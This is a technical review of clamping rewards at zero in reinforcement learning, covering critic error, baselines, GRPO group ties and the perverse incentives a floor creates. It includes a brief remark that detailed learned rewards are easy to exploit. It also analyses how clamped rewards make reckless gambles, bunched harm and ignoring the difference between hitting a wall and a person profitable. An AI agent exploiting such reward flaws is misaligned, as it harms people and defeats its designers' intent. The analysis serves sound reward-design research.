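Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, measured what an unlimited penalty does to a critic. They used PPO on seven simulated tasks: four pendulum systems (Acrobot, Pendubot, Cartpole and Double Cart Pendulum), a quadcopter, a Franka robot arm and a humanoid. In each task, the policy had to reach a target position and stay there. The reward was

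r = r₀ − β·e,

where r₀ depends only on position, e is based on squared speeds, and β sets the weight of the speed penalty. They trained every setting with five seeds, meaning five runs with different random numbers.

The main measure is stable time, the longest period that the system stays nearly still at its target without interruption, averaged over the test runs. For the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with only one motor, both links must be within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright and turning at less than 0.5 radians per second. Without a speed penalty, the policies reached the required state in 87% to 100% of test runs, depending on the task. With the largest penalty, the Acrobot and the Double Cart Pendulum never reached it, and the humanoid's stable time fell from 6.74 seconds to 0.09 seconds.

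Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training for the Pendubot and the Franka arm with e capped at 4, which limited the speed penalty to 4β per step. At β = 1, the cap restored much of the lost performance across the five seeds. The table covers one of those seeds, whose critic they also examined at five late points in training.

| Task | Speed penalty | Stable time (s) | Mean return target | Size of lowest target | Critic's mean squared error |
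|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 | 31.9 | 910 | 320 |
| Pendubot | Raw | 0.018 | −928 | 3,010,000 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped | 5.72 | −245 | 1,150 | 1,040 |
| Franka | None | 14.58 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 0.495 |
| Franka | Raw | 0.008 | −819 | 1,910 | 1,090 |
| Franka | Capped | 9.46 | −99.2 | 187 | 149 |

On the Pendubot, the cap reduced the critic's squared error about 25,000-fold. Each training update used about 2.5 million steps, but a single target of −3 million that the critic missed completely would still raise the mean squared error by 3.7 million, as much as if every prediction were off by 1,900. All the runs already limited the size of the gradient and how far the critic's predictions could move in one update, but these limits were not enough to prevent the failure.

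The penalties and the critic's own predictions may both contribute to the extreme targets. Each target includes the critic's predictions for later steps, so an erratic critic can produce extreme targets that make it more erratic. Zhang and colleagues found sharp, isolated spikes in the raw Pendubot critic's predictions, while the capped critic's predictions varied smoothly around the upright position.

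The Franka results are harder to explain by critic error. With the raw penalty, the arm failed with a squared critic error of 1,090, while the capped Pendubot succeeded with 1,040. Relative to the mean return target, the arm's critic was more accurate, with a typical error of about 4% compared with the Pendubot's 13%. The raw penalty may instead have discouraged movement too strongly. Zhang and colleagues note that a heavily penalised policy can earn a respectable return by approaching too slowly or stopping short of the target. Their humanoid results support this explanation. With large penalties, the critic's error started high and fell as the robot moved less, but the robot still failed.

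The cap therefore both limited the critic's errors and reduced the penalty for fast movement. The experiment cannot show how much each effect contributed, though the huge errors on the Pendubot suggest that the critic was a serious part of the problem there.

The cap was also very different from a floor. Zhang and colleagues limited one penalty term and let the total reward go below zero. The mean return targets stayed negative in both capped runs, so training improved without non-negative rewards. A floor on the total could easily have made results on the Pendubot worse, because r₀ is negative unless the links are close to upright. If both links point the same way, they must be within about 34 degrees of upright for r₀ to be positive, so a pendulum that starts hanging down would get zero reward for most of its swing.

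For both tasks in the table, dropping the penalty worked better than capping it. The policy still learned to brake, because overshooting the target lowers later position rewards, and the critic can predict this from the current speed. But r₀ has to specify the whole target position. When Zhang and colleagues specified only the position and orientation of the Franka's hand, the arm reached the target but its joints kept moving. A tiny speed penalty (β = 0.001) fixed this and gave a stable time of 15.1 seconds.

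### A floor for noisy rewards

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, tested an actual floor at zero. They studied agents whose rewards come from a classifier that is still learning. In one task, the agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit, and the classifier tries to identify the digit from what the window has covered. If the classifier gives the correct digit a probability q and random guessing would give it p, the reward is

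max(q − p, 0).

With ten digits, p is 0.1. If a classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.5. If it gives the correct digit 0.03, the floor raises the reward from −0.07 to 0. The argument for the floor is that a perfect classifier that has seen the image should rarely give the correct digit a lower probability than guessing would, so a negative reward probably reflects a mistake by the classifier, especially early in training. A robot's collision penalty is different because it reflects a real collision.

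Li and colleagues compared training with and without the floor for this linear reward and for a logarithmic one, log q − log p. They used two models for the digit task. In the skill-discovery task, an agent learns to reach distinct places in a four-room grid. In the counting task, a simulated humanoid circles a table and counts partly hidden objects. The results table shows the effect of adding the floor.

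| Task | Linear reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fixed number of moves | About 1% higher accuracy | Almost no change |
| Digits, agent decides when to stop | About 1.5% higher accuracy | Almost no change |
| Skill discovery | About 23 more skills | About 1.5 more skills |
| Object counting | Almost no change | About 3.5% lower accuracy |

Li and colleagues conclude that clipping generally helps. The gain of 23 skills is large, since the agent can learn at most 103. The other differences are small, and with only three seeds per setting, some could be due to chance.

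The large gain from flooring the linear reward can't come from removing large penalties. Skill discovery has 128 possible labels, so p is about 0.008 and the linear reward can never fall below −0.008. The logarithmic reward has no lower limit (a probability of 0.00001 would give −6.7), yet flooring it added only 1.5 skills. If rare large penalties had been the main problem, the floor should have helped the logarithmic reward more.

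A floor may help by removing a penalty for exploration. Without one, an agent that enters an unfamiliar room may get a slightly negative reward only because the classifier has not yet learned to recognise the place. A floor raises that reward to zero. Li and colleagues discuss this problem, known as pessimistic exploration, but their comparison doesn't test whether it explains the gain.

They also ran the digit task with a classifier that had finished training. The clipped linear reward, the unclipped logarithmic reward and a reward for correct answers then performed about equally well. With a classifier that was still learning, the clipped linear reward lost the least performance. This supports their view that noise in the classifier causes much of the trouble, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the floor, because the clipped linear reward also differs from the others in shape. In their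 main comparisons, the logarithmic reward had a floor too, so the linear reward's advantage there came from its shape.

### What is known about walking robots

Searches of papers and the web found no controlled experiment that trains a legged robot with and without a floor on its total reward, although one may exist. The counting task is the closest equivalent, since it uses a simulated robot and PPO, but that robot can only turn left, turn right or stop, and it cannot fall. The legged-robot experiment would be easy to run because the floor is a single on/off setting in LeggedGym-Ex.

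Projects that use a floor usually combine it with other measures. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains robots with many body shapes, applies a floor to a sum that includes tracking rewards and 19 penalties. It also multiplies the penalties by a coefficient between 0 and 1 as a training curriculum, and adds a small alive bonus after the clamp. If training is stable, any of these measures could be responsible.

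Other robot experiments show that a floor isn't always necessary. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, describes runs in which the Unitree G1 received negative rewards at first and then recovered. A virtual harness that supported the robot for the first 2,000 iterations made the recovery faster, raised the final reward, and reduced the variation across the five seeds. Negative rewards early in training can therefore be an obstacle, but a designer can address them by making the robot less likely to fail instead of clipping the negative rewards that the critic learns from.

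More accurate targets can also improve walking. Rudin and colleagues made the critic's targets more accurate by adding an estimate of later rewards when an episode reached its time limit. Compared with training without the estimate, this greatly reduced the critic's loss and raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%. A floor reduces the range of the targets but makes them less accurate.

For walking robots, a floor probably stabilises the critic most when penalties are hard to predict and large compared with the positive rewards. It would do little for a robot whose total reward rarely goes below zero. Even when a floor helps, the benefit might come from removing termination bias rather than from a better critic.

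An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same robot with no clamp, with a floor at zero, and with a negative minimum such as −1. The negative minimum limits large penalties but leaves an incentive to end a bad episode. If the negative minimum works as well as the floor, the benefit probably comes from limiting the size of penalties. If only the floor prevents early falls, termination bias is the more likely cause.

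A fair comparison would score all three robots on falls, tracking accuracy and raw reward. The critic's error would be a poor measure of success. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 cuts the squared error 100-fold without making the critic any better, and a floor that turned every reward into zero would let the critic predict perfectly while the robot learned nothing. The mean clamped reward would also be misleading, since clamping raises it even if the robot's behaviour stays the same.

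## What can the agent still learn from steps at the floor?

A clamp at zero gives every bad step the same reward, so an agent that starts out badly can't tell from the reward which of its attempts were less bad. It can still learn from a step at the floor if the step affects later rewards, or if comparable attempts earned more. If every attempt stays at the floor, the agent can't learn anything from the reward.

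### Learning from what happens next

Suppose the simple robot has two clumsy gaits, one that earns −0.1 per step and another that earns −5. If the robot walks forever and γ = 0.99, the raw returns are −10 and −500, so training on raw rewards would favour the first gait. Clamping makes both returns 0, which removes that preference.

A robot that sometimes earns positive rewards can learn more from steps at the floor, because its critic predicts more reward from promising situations than from poor ones. The stumble described earlier, which lowered the critic's prediction from 2.0 to 1.8, had an advantage of about −0.22. If the robot had started to tip over and the prediction had dropped to 1.0, the advantage would have been −1.01. The update would discourage tipping much more than stumbling, although both steps have a reward of zero. A step at the floor can even have a positive advantage. If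 an awkward lunge raises the prediction from 2.0 to 2.5, its advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 2.5 − 2.0, or about +0.48.

Later rewards also directly affect what the agent learns from a step, because PPO usually adds up the one-step differences from that step onward. The difference l steps later has a weight of (γλ)^l, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a difference 20 steps later still has a weight of about 29%.

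All of this depends on some attempt having earned a positive reward. Until then, the correct predictions and advantages are zero. A new critic's predictions are slightly random, so the first advantages are noise, and they shrink as the critic learns to predict zero. The robot then has to find a rewarding step by chance. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a simulator with 4,096 robots will produce about four successes per round, while a single physical robot will need 1,000 attempts on average for its first success.

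### Why a reward of zero is not neutral

A baseline is a number, such as the critic's prediction, that the algorithm subtracts from the return before it updates the policy. Without a baseline, an attempt with a return of zero causes no update, and any attempt with a positive return becomes more likely. Clamped rewards can't produce a negative return, so in this case the algorithm never directly discourages an action. An action at the floor loses probability only when another action gains it, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

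A policy can settle too early if its updates don't use a baseline. Suppose a robot has one gait with a return of 0.1 and another with a return of 1. Without a baseline, each try of the poor gait makes the robot more likely to try it again. With a baseline of 0.5, the poor gait counts as −0.4 and a return of zero counts as −0.5, so the update discourages both.

In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues call this early settling "committal" behaviour. In their simplest experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1, so the options counted as 2 and 1 and the agent became more likely to repeat whichever it chose. They used natural policy gradient, which makes larger changes for less likely actions. The share of runs that settled on the worthless option rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.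 They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever.

Clamping without a baseline is slightly safer than this, because an option worth exactly zero gets no reinforcement. But the policy can still settle on a mediocre option if its reward is positive. In another experiment, the options were worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs settled on 0.7 when the baseline was low, but none of the 15 runs did when the baseline was the policy's expected reward. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, only the best option would have counted as positive, so every update would have favoured it.

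Baselines do more than reduce random variation in the updates, which is the usual explanation for why they help. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one below it by the same amount. Both gave the same variance, but only the lower one led to runs that got stuck.

The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Wandering earned nothing, so returns were never negative. Lowering the baseline by 1 kept it at or below zero, so no return fell below it and no action was ever discouraged. The agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept the agent exploring for longer and usually gave higher returns, although the policy did not fully settle on the best route.

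*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the policy's true expected return. This baseline helps mainly by making the updates less aggressive. A critic that accurately tracks the clamped rewards should therefore prevent most cases where the agent settles too early on a suboptimal policy. The risk is greater if a designer turns on the clamp partway through training, because a critic that has learned to predict −50 would then make almost all actions, including useless ones, look better than expected.

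### Comparing answers within a group

A language model often gets one score for a whole answer, so no later reward can show which of two bad answers was more promising. Many projects train such models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, instead of using a critic.

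Suppose four answers have raw scores of −2, −1, −0.2 and 0.5. Their average is −0.675, but clamping the scores at zero raises it to 0.125. The table shows how far each score is from the average.

| Raw score | Advantage from raw scores | Clamped score | Advantage from clamped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.325 | 0 | −0.125 |
| −1 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.125 |
| −0.2 | +0.475 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | +1.175 | 0.5 | +0.375 |

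With raw scores, the update encourages the answer that scored −0.2 because it was better than average. Clamping makes the update discourage that answer as much as the one that scored −2.

Discouraging a nearly correct answer may also make it harder for the agent to learn correct answers that share most of its text. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that updates against wrong answers can cause the probability of correct answers to rise only slightly, or even fall. The effect varied between prompts, and the negative updates helped on some.

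GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With this division, clamping changes the advantage of the −0.2 answer in the example from +0.51 to −0.58. The advantage also stops reflecting how good the best answer was. If three clamped scores are zero and one is positive, the positive one always gets an advantage of +1.73, whether its score is 0.5 or 0.01.

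Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested this division on mathematics problems. On easy problems, where the scores soon became nearly identical, dividing by a tiny standard deviation made the updates too large and training unstable. On hard problems, it made little difference. They got more robust results by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.5, an answer that scored 0.01 when the rest of its group scored zero would get an advantage of only 0.015.

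The clamp can also improve a group comparison. If the worst score in the example were −50 instead of −2, the average would fall to about −12.7. After dividing by the standard deviation, the other three answers would have advantages of +0.54, +0.58 and +0.61, so the update would encourage an answer that scored −1 almost as much as the only good one. With clamped scores, the good answer gets +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. A floor therefore helps when one extreme failure would hide the differences between the other answers, but hurts when those differences are mostly below zero.

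If the only possible scores are −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a correct one, the clamp turns the −1 into 0, but GRPO's advantages stay the same.

### When every answer gets the same score

If the raw scores are −2, −1, −0.4 and −0.2, GRPO can still encourage the two better answers. Clamping makes all four scores zero, so the formula for the advantages divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case.

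The chance that all 16 answers in a group are at the floor depends on how often the model gets a positive score. It is 44% if each answer has a 5% chance of a positive score, and 85% if each has a 1% chance. Raw scores that vary continuously would almost never all tie.

Most of the evidence on tied groups comes from tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. These rewards have no negative values to clamp, but they treat all failures as equal, as clamping does. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with 16 answers per problem. All 16 were wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that groups with either all wrong or all right answers made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch.

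More training doesn't necessarily fix the all-wrong groups. *TSPO* (2026) studies models that answer questions by searching over several turns, where a near-miss gets the same zero as a complete failure. At least 40% of groups stayed all wrong throughout training. The model improved mainly on questions it already sometimes got right.

A tied group can still affect the policy if the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the penalty dominated the updates and mostly kept the model from changing.

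### Low variance and slow learning

Larger groups make ties less likely, but they don't solve the underlying problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the expected gradient, the average update that a model would get from unlimited samples. For one prompt, the size of this gradient is at most

6 · L · J · σ^(2/3),

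where L is the length of the answer, J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The limit applies even when the average reward is far from the best possible. If a model earns 1 on half of its answers and 0 on the rest, σ is 0.5. If it succeeds once in 10,000 answers, σ is 0.01, and the limit is about 14 times lower for the same L and J.

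Clamping never increases the gap between two rewards, so it can't increase their variance. In the group of four above, it reduces the standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.22. Multiplying the clamped rewards by a constant would restore the scale but not the differences that the clamp erased.

Razin and colleagues found that three of seven text-generation tasks had many prompts whose rewards were poor on average and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem. A short phase of training on example answers worked better. On some tasks, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

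In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to training time. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a 1,000-fold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also proved that training can be slower with a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly than with a very inaccurate one, if the accurate reward barely separates the answers the model is likely to give. Designers therefore need to check how a floor changes the rewards for their current model's answers, because a floor that rarely matters for a strong model could remove nearly all the variation for a weak one.

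### Skipping tied groups or learning from them

The simplest response to tied groups is to replace them. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. With this step added to its other changes, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%. Discarding tied groups keeps them from diluting the update, but it recovers no information about which wrong answer was closest to correct.

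Resampling can also require many more samples. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that initially gave mixed groups for only about 2% of problems, so filling a batch took about 50 times as many samples. Resampling used 1.5 times as many answers as ordinary GRPO but made only 32 updates, compared with GRPO's 1,056. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) also criticizes this filter for steering training toward problems of middling difficulty, and instead varies the number of answers it samples for each problem. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which prompts will give mixed groups later by training briefly on a small subset of the prompts and measuring how the success rate changes on all of them.

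Other methods learn from the tied groups themselves. Le and colleagues give every word-piece, or token, in an all-wrong group an advantage of

−α · (H_max − H),

where H is the model's uncertainty at that token, H_max is the highest uncertainty in the answer, and α is a constant. The model is penalised most where it was most certain, so it stays free to choose differently at the points where its reasoning could branch. They also reward tokens in all-correct groups. With both changes, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by an average of 5.15 percentage points over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks.

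Feng and colleagues penalise whole wrong answers, and the penalty grows with the model's confidence. A wrong answer to which the model gives probability π scores −π / (D − π), where D depends on how many answers are correct and equals 1 if there is only one. With D = 1, wrong answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 score −1 and −0.11. Their method beat GRPO on a mathematics benchmark with two models, and most of the gain came from the harder problems.

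Neither method can identify which wrong answer was nearly right. In a group with those two answers, Feng and colleagues' method encourages the one the model is less likely to give, even though it may be further from the truth. This makes the model try new answers, which is useful when the old ones keep failing. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) similarly objects that signals based on uncertainty can reinforce confused reasoning. With only tied groups in the training data, its own method, which estimates whether each token is likely to be correct, did 3.2% better on average than Le and colleagues' method.

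When every answer in a group is wrong, a stronger model can show the agent how to improve. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) reports that even a teacher model's token-by-token feedback is mostly negative on such groups, so it also trains the agent on correct solutions written by the teacher. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the teacher's help in the prompt instead. This method outperformed four that change the training objective, including those of Le et al. and Feng et al., on text, image and video tasks with two small models.

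These methods make up for information that a right-or-wrong check never had, whereas clamping a graded score discards information the designer already had. *RLVP* (2026) shows why this matters for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It uses penalties along the way so that attempts in a group can score differently even when all of them succeeded or all failed. Suppose four failed attempts earn 0 for the outcome and lose 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for mistakes. GRPO can learn from those totals, but a clamp applied after the penalties would make all four zero. *RLVP* also warns that a detailed reward from a learned model is easy to exploit, so more variation helps only if it reflects real differences in quality.

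### Initial predictions and exploration

A floor can also change which actions an agent tries early in learning. This is easiest to see in agents that learn a value for each action, called a Q-value, and usually choose the action with the highest value. A new network predicts values near zero for all actions. If each step in a maze gives a reward of -0.1, the values of the actions the agent has tried fall below those of untried actions, so the agent explores without a special bonus. A floor at zero turns the -0.1 into zero, so the values of tried and untried actions both stay near zero until the agent finds the goal.

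*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) works out this effect for constant shifts. Adding b to every reward raises the true values by b / (1 − γ), as long as the episode doesn't end early. If the network's predictions start near zero, this is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting the predictions at −b / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is like starting each prediction 50 points higher, which makes the agent optimistic about anything it hasn't tried. Adding 0.5 is like starting each prediction 50 points lower, which makes the agent pessimistic about untried actions, so it tends to repeat what has already worked.

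The experiments used a car that must build up speed to climb a hill and four grid-navigation tasks. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration. Adding a novelty bonus made the agent perform worse than with no bonus, because the bonus was positive almost everywhere at first. Shifting the same bonus below zero made it helpful. Reaching the goal ends the episode in tasks like these, so a negative shift also strengthens the incentive to finish, which may account for some of the gain.

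Pessimism helped when the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Such an agent can't test its guesses, so overrating an untried action is dangerous. In this setting, adding a positive constant to the reward improved the results, and subtracting one made them worse.

A clamp acts like a positive shift applied only to steps with negative rewards, so it should make this kind of agent explore less when familiar actions are the ones with negative rewards. It may have made Li and colleagues' skill-discovery agent explore more, since that agent could get negative rewards for entering unfamiliar places.

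Policy-gradient agents can show a weaker version of the same effect. If the critic starts near zero and the raw rewards are negative, every action the robot tries turns out worse than the critic predicted, so the update shifts probability toward other actions. A floor removes this effect, but many versions of PPO already weaken it by subtracting the batch's average advantage. A floor therefore probably affects exploration less in robots trained this way than in agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value.

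## Which behaviours does a floor make more profitable?

A floor at zero favours behaviours that mix gains with losses, because the clamp keeps the gains and cancels the losses. An agent that explores and learns well from clamped rewards may therefore settle on a policy that scores badly on the raw rewards. It may take reckless gambles, do extra damage on steps that are already bad, pack its penalties into a single step, or go back and forth to earn the same reward repeatedly.

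### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy that is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can also safely add hints of a certain kind. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

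F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. It is safe because the potentials along the way cancel. If the agent moves through states s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards come to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁).

If every final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards for a whole episode add up to −Φ(s₁), whatever route the agent takes. Klassen (2016) goes through the proof for single actions in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

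The clamp adds something to the reward too, since it gives back the full loss on every step below zero. Call the discounted total of these additions a policy's forgiven losses. Then, for every policy,

clamped return = raw return + forgiven losses.

Shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy that starts from the same state, but the losses that clamping removes differ between policies. Suppose the best policy's raw return is 2 higher than another policy's. If clamping removes 3 more in losses from the other policy, that policy's clamped return is 1 higher.

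Ng and colleagues also showed that any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof covers only rewards that the designer adds, and that it relies on an assumption about how the environment moves between states. A clamp can therefore be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check whether it is.

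*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which a change to the rewards leaves the best actions unchanged in a known environment. In effect, the designer works out the value of every state under the new reward and checks that the best actions in each state are the same as before. Keeping the individual rewards in order is not enough. For example, an even chance of +4 or −6 averages −1, which is worse than a sure +1. Changing the −6 to −1 keeps the three rewards in order but raises the average to 1.5, so the gamble becomes the better choice. Clamping at zero doesn't even keep the order, because it makes −0.3 and −5 equal.

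These results concern which policy is best, not how easily an algorithm finds it. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a constant shift that left the optimal policy unchanged but made PPO learn very poorly. The shift produced large critic errors, and because the critic and the policy shared one limit on the size of their updates, the policy could hardly change. Learning improved after the researchers gave the critic and the policy separate networks and limits and tuned the settings further. A clamp can instead make learning easier while changing which policy is best.

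### Gambles with a hidden downside

Suppose the simple robot can choose between a sure +1 and an even chance of +4 or −6. The gamble's average reward is

raw: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1

clamped: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = +2.

The sure option is worth 1 either way. The robot should refuse the gamble under raw rewards and accept it under clamped rewards.

This happens because max(0, r) is convex: it is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The average clamped reward of a gamble lies on such a line, while the clamp of its average raw reward lies on the graph at the same value of r. For this gamble, the line runs from a height of 0 at r = −6 to 4 at r = 4. At the average raw reward, r = −1, the line is at 2 and the graph is at 0.

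Clamping favours a gamble over a sure reward with the same average only if the gamble has outcomes on both sides of zero. An even chance of 1 or 3 is worth 2 with or without the clamp. When a gamble does cross zero, the size of the loss stops mattering. An even chance of +4 or −6 has a clamped average of 2, and the average would still be 2 if the loss were −600. At even odds, such a gamble beats a sure +1 whenever the prize is above 2, but under raw rewards the prize would have to exceed the loss by more than 2.

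A floor encourages gambling most when the safe option also earns zero after clamping. Suppose the robot is off balance and can either recover carefully, for a reward of −0.1, or lunge, with a 5% chance of +1 and a 95% chance of −10. The lunge has an average reward of −9.45 before clamping and 0.05 after, while the careful recovery is clamped to 0. If both options leave the robot in the same position afterward, lunging therefore has the higher expected clamped reward.

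That last condition matters because the robot still loses any later rewards that a bad outcome prevents. If it normally earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, its rewards from the next step onward add up to 99 after discounting. A gamble with an even chance of a fall that ends the episode therefore loses it 49.5 on average, far more than the 1 point it gains by choosing the gamble in the first example. A floor therefore encourages gambles mainly when the robot can keep earning rewards after the damage, as it could after knocking over a vase.

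Economists have studied the same payoffs in accident law. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people and firms that cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since the victim can collect no more than that. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $1,000 but the expected payment is only $300. An activity that brings in $500 is then worthwhile for that person, although the expected harm is twice what it earns. Shavell's own example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

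Limited assets also reduce the incentive to take care. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any accident they cause. In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care under this rule, and care then increases with assets. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because anyone who takes proper care is not liable.

A robot with clamped rewards can lose only the positive reward it would otherwise earn on that step. Suppose a step earns 0.6 before any collision penalty, a collision subtracts 5, and the robot has a 10% chance of colliding. It can slow down, which reduces the reward by 0.1 and halves the chance of a collision.

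| | Full speed | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without a collision | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a collision | 10% | 5% |
| Average raw reward | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average clamped reward | 0.54 | 0.475 |

When the robot slows down, its raw reward more than doubles but its clamped reward falls. As in Shavell's model, the robot benefits from taking care only when it has enough to lose. Here, the step's reward would have to exceed 1.9 before the collision penalty is subtracted.

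Hitting the floor is less severe than bankruptcy in one way, because the robot loses only one step's reward and starts the next step without debt, whereas a bankrupt company has lost everything it owned.

### Free violations

In the first section's example, a collision brought the simple robot's raw reward down to −0.3. A second collision on the same step would lower it to −1.2, but the clamped reward would still be zero, so the second collision adds no penalty.

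If further harm is free, even a small later benefit is enough to make it profitable. Suppose the robot's foot is caught under a pipe. It can work the foot loose gently over three steps, at −0.5 per step, or wrench it free in one step, at −20. Afterward, it earns 1 per step indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| | Gentle | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| Clamped return | 97.0 | 99.0 |

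Under the clamp, the two methods differ only in that wrenching the foot free lets the robot start walking two steps sooner. This would be true even if the penalty for wrenching were 2,000 instead of 20.

Making the collision penalty larger does nothing to fix this behaviour once the step's reward is at the floor. If a step earns a reward of 0.6 before the penalty, a collision can remove at most 0.6, so the robot loses the same amount whether the penalty is 0.9 or 9.

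Raising one penalty can weaken the others. Suppose a step earns 1 for speed and loses 0.4 for torque and 0.5 for a collision, for a total of 0.1. If the robot reduces its torque enough to halve that penalty, its reward rises to 0.3. With a collision penalty of 0.9, the two totals would be −0.3 and −0.1, and the floor raises both to zero. The robot then has no immediate reason to limit its torque during a collision.

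The same limit removes distinctions between kinds of harm. A designer might set a penalty of 1 for brushing against a wall and 1,000 for hitting a person. On a step that would otherwise earn a reward of 0.6, either event reduces the reward by 0.6, to zero. Unless the two events affect later rewards differently, the agent has no reason to prefer brushing the wall to hitting the person. The floor preserves the designer's ranking only among harms small enough to leave the step's reward above zero.

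### Bunching penalties together

An agent can also gain by concentrating its penalties. Suppose the robot earns 1 for speed on each of four steps, and its route involves a certain amount of scraping that it can spread out or do all at once. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Penalties on the four steps | Raw total | Clamped rewards | Clamped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
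| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | −36 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The first three rows have the same total penalty and the same raw return. The third has the highest clamped return of the three because each step at the floor loses the robot only the 1 it would have earned there. The robot therefore earns most by taking as few bad steps as possible, however bad they are. The last row involves ten times as much harm as the first but earns 3 more. Convexity explains both this result and the gambles, except that here several steps replace the several possible outcomes.

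Bunching can defeat the purpose of a squared penalty, which designers use to penalise one violent effort more than several mild ones. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, minus the square of its torque, and needs four units of torque in total to climb a ledge. If it uses one unit per step for four steps, its raw total is 4 − 4 = 0. If it uses all four units in one step and none in the other three, its raw total is 4 − 16 = −12. With each step's reward clamped at zero, the smooth climb still earns 0, but the violent one earns 3 because its penalty affects only one step.

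A floor that applies to every step especially limits the penalty for brief, intense events. In the ANYmal training, a step lasts 0.02 seconds and perfect tracking earns 0.03. A collision that lasts one step can therefore reduce the total reward by at most about 0.03, however hard it is, apart from its effects on later steps. A much gentler scrape that cancels the tracking reward for a full second reduces the total by 1.5, or 50 times as much. Halving the step length would halve the maximum loss from a one-step collision, because the software multiplies each weight by that length.

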